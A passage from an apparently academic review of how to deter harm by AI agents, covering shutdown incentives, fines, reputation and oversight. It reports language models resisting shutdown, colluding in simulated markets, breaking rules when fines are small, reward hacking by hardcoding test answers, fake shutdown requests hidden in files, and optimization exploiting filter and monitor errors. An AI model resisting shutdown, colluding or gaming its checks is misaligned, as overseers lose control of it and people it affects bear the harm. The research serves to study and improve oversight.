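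Conitzer shows that this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities includes a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI with abilities between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- That AI escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

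Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses the proof mainly to show what could go wrong. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The AI might pursue a different goal from the one they specified, or make large changes to the world to ensure its own shutdown. People might also come to depend on an AI that one day reaches the switch.

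The approach also reverses the effect of punishment. If an overseer shuts down agents that destroy files, an agent whose goal is to be shut down has a reason to destroy files. Conitzer's design therefore needs to give the agent an easier way to get shut down than causing harm.

### Why no fixed penalty means "never disobey"

Designers could instead add to the objective a bonus b for obeying a shutdown command, or an equal penalty for disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues show that, for a single task, this works as long as b exceeds the most the agent could gain by disobeying. If the agent could gain up to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough.

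The required bonus grows with the amount of work at stake. An agent that could finish 12 such tasks by ignoring the command would gain up to 120, so a bonus of 100 would fail. If the agent's workload has no upper limit, enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus, so no fixed penalty can express "never disobey a shutdown command." An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 7 is no greater than infinity plus 2, and the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

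Benavoli and colleagues' solution gives obedience strict priority over the task. The agent must obey a command to keep running as well as a command to shut down. Learning this priority from people's choices is difficult. If the data do not record what the person commanded, the agent learns to favour shutdown or to avoid it, depending on which choice was more common.

Giving a rule strict priority can make an agent refuse ordinary tasks when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues imagine a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list. The robot might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning is clear, provided that the agent can be stopped safely, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot. They leave open how to build a system with strict priorities.

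Other work points towards a strict rule. *Human Control* (2023) proves that if an agent is not certain to obey, there is some version of the human's interests under which it does worse than it would by shutting down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also ranks values by strict priority. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi's agent provably accepts correction without having to be uncertain about what people want.

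### Do agents generally resist?

Much of this work assumes that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown, usually because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, some of which, such as respecting people's wishes, may count against resisting, so showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that it serves all of them together.

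Thornley gives a more formal argument, proving that under six conditions an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcomes it expects when nobody presses it. Thorstad objects that a request can change those preferences. A dog may prefer to eat something it found in the street and still drop it when told to. An agent that hears an urgent request may also conclude that continuing would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game.

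In a third argument, Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In suitably constructed new situations, the agent would get more reward by staying on under most of these functions. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because trained models apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

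Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, but accepts that some current systems resist in some situations. That concession matters more for ordinary harms such as deleted files, where an agent could miss the danger or judge it too small to stop for.

### How often language models stop when told

The best-known evidence of resistance comes from Schlatter and colleagues, who told 13 language models, partway through a set of mathematics problems, that they were about to be shut down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that placed shutdown above everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when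 the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although the system prompt normally takes precedence.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models had misunderstood what they were supposed to do. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained to three leading models exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have made resistance more likely if the models had a drive for self-preservation.

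*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which Thornley also co-authored, tested seven newer models. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked each model to respond. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in each of the three settings.

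The rates changed when the models could not check who had sent the request. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response to these fake requests was to carry on.

| Model, on command-line tasks | Failed to stop, sender verifiable | Failed to stop, sender not verifiable | Stopped for a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
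| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some failures to stop may reflect caution about fake requests. Claude Fable 5 often ignored stop requests it couldn't verify but was rarely fooled by fake ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason models gave for continuing was that the request looked suspicious.

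In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model's check had shown that the signature was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every case. Some models' outputs stated that the task came first or was almost finished. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but these results are harder to attribute to unclear instructions.

Biyani and colleagues measured only whether a model stops once a request arrives, not whether it would try to prevent the request. Tests of resistance to the shutdown itself can give much higher figures. Faisal (2026) reports on the news site Paktechstan that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40% of relevant tests without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the audit, and Concordia stressed that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use.

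The reasons given for shutdown in *ShutdownMod* included a cancelled task, an emergency elsewhere and a nearly exhausted budget, but never harm caused by the agent. The low failure rates are encouraging for using shutdown to correct an agent, but they don't show whether the threat of shutdown would lead a language model to act carefully in the first place.

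## Fines, lost access and lost reputation

Most sanctions leave an agent running but take away money, tools or reputation. Like the threat of shutdown, they deter only an agent or operator that expects them and would be worse off under them.

### Becker's condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out what is still the standard theory of deterrence. A rational actor breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty it expects, so a sanction deters only if

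p × S > G,

where p is the probability of detection, S is the size of the sanction and G is the gain from the violation. In the disk-space example, G is 3. A 10% chance of a fine of 20 costs the agent 2 on average. The fast route is then worth 8 against the careful route's 7, and the fine fails. A 10% chance of a fine of 40 costs 4, which lowers the fast route to 6, and the agent switches.

For an agent that cares only about average outcomes, a larger fine can make up for weaker detection. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 30 to deter it, and at 5% it must exceed 60. A fine equal to the true harm of 15 works only if the chance of detection is above 20%. The agent acts on its own estimate of that chance, so news of an audit can change its behaviour even if the real chance stays the same.

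The payer's wealth limits the fine. If a harmful act gains 3 and the account behind the agent holds 25, a 10% chance of losing the whole account is an expected loss of only 2.5, which is too small to deter the act. The authority would have to raise the chance of detection above 12%.

### Agents without money, memory or a fixed identity

An AI agent usually owns nothing, so a fine falls on whoever deployed it. The fine can still change the agent's behaviour if the operator responds by retraining the agent, adding a filter or choosing another model. It can also work if the operator has told the agent to save money and the agent has information about the fine. Idowu and colleagues warn that fines may be unfair to operators, because nobody can easily trace a harmful outcome to particular weights or training episodes, and the operator may not have programmed the behaviour. But an operator who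 pays nothing for harm has little financial reason to prevent it.

If an agent has no memory between runs, a fine won't affect its choices in later runs unless someone puts a record of the fine in its input or uses the fine in training.

Reputation depends on a lasting identity. A platform could give each agent a trust score based on its past conduct and offer agents with low scores fewer valuable transactions. It could also confine offenders to a few trading partners or a test market before banning them. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could escape these penalties by changing 1% of a sanctioned model and deploying it under a new name. Suppose a bad score would cost the disk-space agent's operator 40 in lost work, but a new account with a clean record costs 2. The operator can then lose at most 2, so at a 10% chance of detection the expected loss is 0.2. A platform can make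 the loss larger by starting every newcomer on a low score, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. False alarms can still ruin a careful agent's record.

Unlike a fine or lost reputation, lost access can keep an agent from repeating a harm even if it never foresaw the sanction and has nothing to lose. For example, an agent that has lost its delete command can't delete more files. This protection also ends if the agent can return under another name.

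### A fine that increased the offence

In Becker's theory, a fine can be too small to work, but it cannot increase the behaviour it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that it can. The study covered ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract stated no consequence for lateness.

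For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed behind. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was small but not trivial. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had one.

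| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine begins | Weeks 9–16, fine continues | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed that high after they removed it. The two groups had not differed significantly beforehand, and the centres without a fine showed no trend. The sample is small and the researchers followed the centres for only four weeks after the fine ended, but the rise is much too large to be chance.

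### Price or information?

The best-known interpretation, reflected in the paper's title, is that parents saw the teacher's extra time as a favour while lateness was free, and tried not to abuse it. On this view, the fine turned that time into a service with a price, and parents bought as much as they found convenient. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 IQ test questions. Those promised a further 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing more, which suggests that a tiny payment can weaken a sense of obligation.

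Interpreting the fine as a price does not by itself explain the last four weeks, after the fine was removed. The teacher's time should then have become a favour again, and lateness should have fallen. To explain why it didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

Their rival explanation is that the fine gave parents information, without necessarily changing anyone's sense of obligation. At first, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict owner might have expelled their child. They learned from the fine that this owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. They tested this over several weeks, met no harsher response and came late more often. They still knew this after the fine was withdrawn. This explains both the rise and its persistence, but only if parents had feared something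 worse than a fine, and the researchers did not ask them.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may have less reason to hurry when others are late, because a teacher already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two. The fine may have moved the centres from a stable pattern of few late parents to a stable pattern of many. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether this explanation is right, and they accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

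### Twelve models and a small fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for the same effect in language models. Each of twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant, told to be cost-conscious. An employee asked it to choose among five suppliers of printer toner. Three had no environmental certificate and charged $2,800 to $3,100. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, took longer to deliver and had worse reviews. A note from the legal department described a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, which in its strictest wording required a certified supplier.

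Obeying therefore cost at least $2,400. The note either left out enforcement or described one of three levels:

- Small fine: $2,400, with detection "unlikely but possible". The researchers put the chance at about 20%, for an expected fine of $480.
- Medium fine: $4,800, with detection "possible", for an expected fine of about $2,400.
- Large fine: $7,200, with detection "likely", for an expected fine of about $5,760.

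Becker's condition implies that an assistant that cares only about money should break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and obey under the large one. The next table shows the share of answers in which the assistant chose a certified supplier. In the last two columns, the note mentioned that the regulation existed but contained no instructions.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Command, medium fine | Command, large fine | Information, no fine | Information, small fine |
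|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 96% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 70% | 93% | 19% | 19% |

Adding a small fine to the command cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, and larger fines restored it. Five other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, stayed at 100% under the small fine. Drops were more common when the note only gave information instead of a command. In that case, the small fine lowered compliance by 30 points or more in six models. Each figure is based on at most 25 answers, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, but the largest drops are well beyond that.

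Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a penalty turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. But their note about a small fine also revealed that detection was unlikely. A model that had assumed serious legal trouble could have learned from the note that little would happen, just as the parents in the daycare study may have learned that the owner was lenient. So the experiment can't distinguish between the two readings of that study.

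The researchers also replaced "fine" with other words while keeping the amounts the same. At the medium level, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 64% of the time when the note used "fine" and 28% when it used "charge", which fits the idea that commercial language makes breaking the rule seem like a purchase. But "surcharge", an equally commercial word, gave 60%, and "penalty" gave 48%, so the results are at best weak support for the price reading.

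When there was no prohibition to weaken, a fine had the opposite effect and increased compliance. If the note stated that the regulation wasn't mandatory, GPT-OSS-120B never chose a certified supplier when there was no fine, but it chose one 74% of the time when there was a small fine, even though the cheapest supplier was still the best choice financially.

News of real enforcement raised compliance more than the stated threat did. In the information version with a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the employee mentioned that another office had just paid a fine for the same thing. That office had paid $4,800, twice the amount in the note, so the message made the penalty seem both more likely and larger. Pressure on the company's reputation also raised compliance when there was no fine, from an average of 69% to 94% when the company's background notes reported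 criticism from local community groups.

Other pressures overrode the fines. One version added a board policy of cutting costs wherever the expected fine was smaller than the cost of obeying the rule, which is nearly Becker's condition written as an instruction. Under the large fine, this policy favours the certified supplier, yet five models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, obeyed the rule in at most 4% of cases. They seem to have followed the general push to save money without comparing the two amounts. Urgency had a similar effect. In the information version with a small fine, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time once the employee added that the certified suppliers' delivery was too slow. The gain from breaking the rule had also grown, because obeying meant missing the deadline.

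The assistant in these tests owned nothing, remembered nothing and would never pay the fine itself.

### Sanctions that someone enforces

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents income they could lose and a record of their losses. Two language models each ran a firm in a simulated market with two products. Every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models were told to maximize long-run profit. They could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 past rounds and kept notes between rounds. Firms in such a market can collude without communicating by dividing it, so that each makes mostly one product and leaves the other to its rival.

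The researchers compared three regimes, running each 90 times with three models and every pairing of them. The first had no rules. In the second, the instructions prohibited collusion and market division and warned that the authorities might be watching. In the third, a program checked each firm's output against fixed thresholds. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the firm's profit for the round. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm. Two rounds of good conduct earned a credit that could reduce the fine.

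| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with Becker's condition, which requires the chance of a sanction times its size to at least equal the extra profit from collusion. The threat of sanctions alone did not produce the result. The program issued 427 fines across the 90 runs, and 81 runs saw at least one warning, fine or suspension. Many firms evidently changed their behavior only after the program acted against them, which agents without notes or a visible history could not have done.

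The fines may not explain the whole effect. Every round, each firm also received a notice of its status and its rival's, with advice on how to recover, such as making more of both products. None of the three regimes sent these notices without collecting fines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The program also checked for the same two patterns that the researchers used to score collusion: specialization by each firm and concentration in each product. A firm could have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

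### Fines that did little

In a second market experiment from the same year, by contrast, fines did not reliably reduce collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), small DeepSeek models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. Full competition would lead to a price of about $1.47 and complete collusion to about $1.93. On a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for the profits of complete collusion, two firms told only to maximize profit scored 0.44. Adding a "warden", the same model with instructions to keep prices low by fining firms, lowered the score only to 0.39, a change well within the margin of error. Across six versions of the experiment, with two or three firms and different instructions, adding the warden lowered the score in three and raised it in three.

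The most obvious reason is the size of the fines. The warden was told to fine as little as possible and leave profits almost untouched, and its fines averaged about 3–5% of profit. In the basic two-firm version, each firm earned about 27.4 per round without a warden, compared with 22.3 under full competition, so collusion was worth about 5 per round. A 4% fine takes back little more than 1 of that. Even if collusion were always detected, such a fine would fall far short of Becker's condition. The fines in *Institutional AI*, by contrast, could take a firm's entire profit for the round.

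The enforcers differed too. One was a program that applied fixed thresholds and told firms how to avoid the next fine. The other was a small language model using its own judgment, and the pricing firms' standard instructions did not mention fines. Those firms saw past prices and profits but kept no notes.

The firms' models may also have been too weak to respond sensibly. When told to maximize profit but avoid collusion, the small DeepSeek model raised its average price to $1.90 and earned less. The same instruction alone was enough to stop GPT-5.4 from colluding in this game. It priced at $1.47, and its collusion score fell from 0.20 to zero.

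The two experiments differ in all these ways, and in whether firms choose prices or quantities, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Their results on deterrence are compatible, since only one experiment tested fines large enough to deter. But their results conflict on written prohibitions, which seem to work for some models and markets but not others.

### Instructions are not a harm term

*Institutional AI* did not test whether outside enforcement works better than putting a penalty for harm in the objective. Its written prohibition was text in the prompt, and the models had the same weights in all three regimes. The result shows that enforced sanctions can work where an instruction fails, but training a model with a penalty for dividing the market might have worked better or worse than either. In the simulations by Chica and colleagues described earlier, a penalty of that kind almost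 eliminated collusion, but the programs were much simpler and the market was different.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training models on the record of sanctions, either by having them imitate firms that complied or by rewarding profit minus penalties. The second method would make the fine a harm term in the objective. Researchers could then compare penalties in the objective with outside sanctions more directly, using three groups of firms in the same market: firms trained this way with no enforcer, untrained firms facing the enforcer, and untrained firms given only the written prohibition.

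## What happens when the harm estimate is wrong

Harm terms, filters, shutdowns and fines all depend on somebody's estimate of harm. In the disk-space example, this estimate was mostly assumed to be right. When it is wrong, the result depends on the kind of error and the method using the estimate.

### Wrong scale, missing harm and false alarms

Suppose the harm weight λ is 1, the task rewards are again 10 and 7, and the true harm on the fast route is 15.

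The estimate may have the wrong scale. Any estimate above 3 keeps the agent on the careful route, so the designers can underestimate the harm by almost 80% and still prevent it. An estimate of 2 is too low, but a weight above 1.5 compensates for it.

The estimate may omit the harm entirely. For example, if the estimator counts only deleted files and the fast route overwrites files instead, the estimated harm is 0. The route then scores 10 − λ · 0 = 10, whatever the weight λ.

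The estimator may also overestimate harm. If it assigns a harm of 8 to the careful route, that route scores −1, the fast route scores −5 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. With any weight between about 0.43 and 0.87, the agent would choose the careful route again. Correcting an overestimate therefore requires a lower weight and correcting an underestimate requires a higher one, but the same weight applies to both.

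The same errors affect outside enforcement differently. In the table, the filter blocks any route with an estimated harm above 1. The fine equals the estimated harm and applies to a random half of runs.

| Error | Harm term | Filter | Shutdown | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route estimated at 2 | Agent takes the fast route | Blocks the fast route | Overseer may think the damage too small to stop | Expected fine of 1, so agent takes the fast route |
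| Fast route estimated at 0 | Agent takes the fast route | Lets it through | Nobody stops it | No fine |
| Careful route estimated at 8 | Agent does nothing | Blocks both routes | Overseer stops a harmless run | Careful route is worth 3 and fast route 2.5, so agent takes the careful route |

The filter is least affected by an estimate with the wrong scale, because the estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. The fine works despite the false alarm only because the authority happens to check half the runs, which has the same effect as a weight of 0.5. If the authority checked every run, the agent would do nothing. False alarms also give an agent less reason to accept shutdown, as in the off-switch game.

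If the estimate omits a harm, all four methods fail at first. But the owners will eventually notice that their files are gone, and anyone who can still impose a penalty then can use their reports.

### A price or a limit under uncertainty

Designers can misjudge the agent's gain as well as the harm. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which of these errors matters when choosing between a price on harm and a limit on it.

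Suppose a sales agent can make x hundred phone calls outside business hours. Its designers believe the calls are worth 10x − x²/2, so each additional hundred is worth less than the last. Every hundred calls also does 4 units of harm by annoying people. The best number of calls is 600, where the value of the next call equals its harm. The designers can reach it either by penalizing the agent 4 units per hundred calls or by capping the calls at 600.

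Suppose the designers wrongly estimate the harm at 2 per hundred calls. If they set a price of 2 per hundred calls, the agent makes 800 calls. If they use a limit instead, they set it at 800. Either way, the total value, counting the true harm, falls from 18 to 16. Both methods lead to the same number of calls because designers who know the agent's gain can predict its response to any price.

An error about the gain has different effects from an error about the harm. Suppose the calls are actually worth 12x − x²/2, but the designers have already set their price or limit using the lower figure. The next table compares harm of 4x, which grows at a constant rate, with harm of 2x², which grows faster as the number of calls increases.

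| | Harm of 4x | Harm of 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| Price set in advance, per hundred calls | 4 | 8 |
| Calls made under the price, in hundreds | 8 | 4 |
| Calls made under the limit, in hundreds | 6 | 2 |
| Best number of calls, in hundreds | 8 | 2.4 |
| Value lost under the price | 0 | 6.4 |
| Value lost under the limit | 2 | 0.4 |

With steady harm, the price is still right, and the agent uses its extra gain to make more calls, as it should. With accelerating harm, the agent responds to the same price by making far too many. In Weitzman's formula, adapted to this case, the price beats the limit by

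σ²(g − k) / 2g²,

where σ² is the average squared error in the estimated gain from one more unit, g is how fast that gain falls and k is how fast the harm from one more unit rises. Here σ² is 4 and g is 1. The formula gives 2 when k is 0 and −6 when k is 4, which match the differences in the table. The error about harm does not appear.

The formula treats the gain and harm curves as roughly quadratic and the two errors as independent. If the agent tends to gain most in the cases where it does most harm, the limit has a further advantage, because an agent facing a price causes more harm in those cases. A limit also does better when g is close to zero, since a small error in the price then causes a large change in behaviour. The disk-space agent is an extreme case because it switches completely from one route to the other at a weight of 0.2.

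Prices do better when many agents have different and independent gains, because a single price lets those with the most to gain do more and holds back the rest. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that when pollution crosses borders, each jurisdiction can still use the original formula to choose between prices and quantities, provided that the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent.

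Weitzman adds that the comparison stops mattering if planners can keep adjusting and producers respond immediately. Training with an adaptive λ comes close to this, but nobody corrects λ after training ends.

### Why optimization finds the errors

With only two routes, an error matters only if it happens to fall on one of them. A real agent may have thousands of ways to finish a task, and training searches for the one with the highest score. If h is the true harm and ĥ the estimate, that score is

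r − λĥ = (r − λh) + λ(h − ĥ).

The first bracket is the score the agent would receive if the estimate were right. The second term works as a bonus for actions whose harm the designers underestimate, and raising λ increases this bonus along with the penalty. The agent doesn't have to recognize the flaw to exploit it. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, keeping high-scoring outputs can turn a rare error into a common one.

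*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability before training | True acceptability | Score from the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C has the highest score, so full optimization produces C every time, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4. The score looks reliable before training because A beats B on both measures and C rarely appears.

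Moderate optimization would have helped. When training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the score and β is the strength of optimization, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Average acceptability rises to 0.85 at a β of 50 but has dropped to 0.55 by 200.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this pattern within its model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the flawed reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But if the designers restrict the agent's abilities enough and one further condition holds, some flawed reward still improves on the present situation, whatever amount of information they convey.

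Whether strong optimization helps or hurts also depends on how extreme the errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for the case where a score is the true value plus an error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest scores keeps working. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. It is probably often harmful when the score depends on a harm estimate, because the reward for clearing a disk is limited, while an overlooked harm can be as large as the loss of everything on the disk.

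Strong optimization also tends to produce unusual behaviour, which the estimator's training data barely covered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the point where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. The Road Runner agent that waited in a corner of the screen had found such a gap in its Blocker's training data. In other known cases, a boat-racing agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, and language models wrote fixed answers into a program to pass its tests.

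Even an error too small to make a bad action score highest can cause harm during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad action whose score is above the agent's current average but below the best available. If the estimated harm of the fast route were 6, that route would score 4, less than the careful route's 7. But an untrained agent averaging 0 might still spend a long time on the fast route, destroying files, before it found the careful one.

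One remedy is to combine several estimates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why this reduces the damage from optimizing a flawed reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. Another remedy is to be deliberately pessimistic about harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies its limit to an inflated upper bound on the estimated harm rather than to the estimate itself. This guards against underestimates but causes more false alarms. None of these remedies accounts for a harm that every estimate omits.

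### When an outside enforcer makes the same mistakes

Filtering out harmful answers removes the trade-off between reward and harm, but optimizing for reward can still exploit the filter's errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a system that generates many answers, discards those a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and choosing by reward can make these more common among the answers returned.

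Suppose 1% of the answers the filter accepts are unsafe, and that these always earn more reward than the safe ones. If the system draws one accepted answer, it returns an unsafe one 1% of the time. If it draws 100 from the same filter and returns the one with the highest reward, it returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of them is unsafe. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An enforcer adds protection only if its errors differ from those in the agent's objective. Suppose the harm term misses 1 in 100 destructive routes, and training leads the agent to them. A filter that uses the same estimate lets all of those routes through, while one that also misses 1 in 100, but for unrelated reasons, stops 99% of them.

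That protection weakens if the agent trains with the filter in place, because training then favours the routes that both estimates miss. If the errors are independent, such routes are only 1 in 10,000, but a long search may still find them. Designers who want an independent check therefore have a reason to keep some of its results out of training.

Adding a second model is not enough to make errors independent, because two language models trained on similar text may overlook the same harms. Two filters built from the same list of forbidden actions will share its omissions. The people an agent affects are a better source of information about harm, because they can report damage that nobody predicted. Two designs from 2026 rely on observed harm in this way, though in different forms.

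### Calibrated Collective Oversight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper that William Overman and Mohsen Bayati published in May 2026, adjusts the weight of an impact penalty while the agent is working. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple programs, then scores each action and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ adds up how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline, much as in attainable utility preservation. A program carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ, observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

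λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the loss rate the designers will accept and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, each fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one action in 20 is harmful. The rule is almost the same as the one that adapts λ during training, but here it changes only which of the agent's proposals the program carries out.

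Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the program always chooses the baseline. Once λ reaches λ̄, no harm occurs and λ can only fall, so it never exceeds λ̄ by more than one step. Harm above the accepted rate pushes λ up, and because λ cannot rise for long, neither can the excess harm. With λ̄ at 1, λ₀ at 0 and the values above, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

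The proof assumes that:

- the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite;
- the baseline never causes harm;
- every other action has a penalty above zero;
- the program observes the true loss after each action.

These assumptions determine which errors the method can correct. If the overseers recognize only a fifth of the harm in an action, λ rises until the penalty is large enough. If they score a harmful action the same as the baseline, Δ is zero and no value of λ can penalize the action, just as when the objective omits a harm. Random errors in the observed loss average out over time, but a steady bias does not. If a judge always reports losses 0.1 too low, a target of 5% can lead to a true loss rate of 15%.

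Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that track ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. The table gives results from ten 100-step runs of the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

| Method | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
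| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The rates stayed close to their targets, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. But separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 also detected the violations that set λ, so a violation they missed would not have raised it. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the test satisfied the assumption of a harmless baseline by construction.

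A second test had a more reliable measure of harm. The researchers secretly told a coding agent to insert a security flaw in about half of 300 software tasks, so they knew which of its patches were unsafe. Ten weaker overseers each saw the patch and four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed patch in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% without oversight. The share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% achieved by always choosing the agent's least thorough patch.

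λ rises only after harm has occurred, so the method suits frequent, limited harms. Overman and Bayati accept that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

### A reputation penalty based on complaints

The platform running an online marketplace may never learn the true loss. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models write product listings and often invent attributes such as "organic". Under competitive pressure, models told to be honest still invented 63–80% of the attributes they added. The platform sees only complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

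If H is the share of buyers harmed, the expected complaint rate is

D = p₁H + p₀(1 − H),

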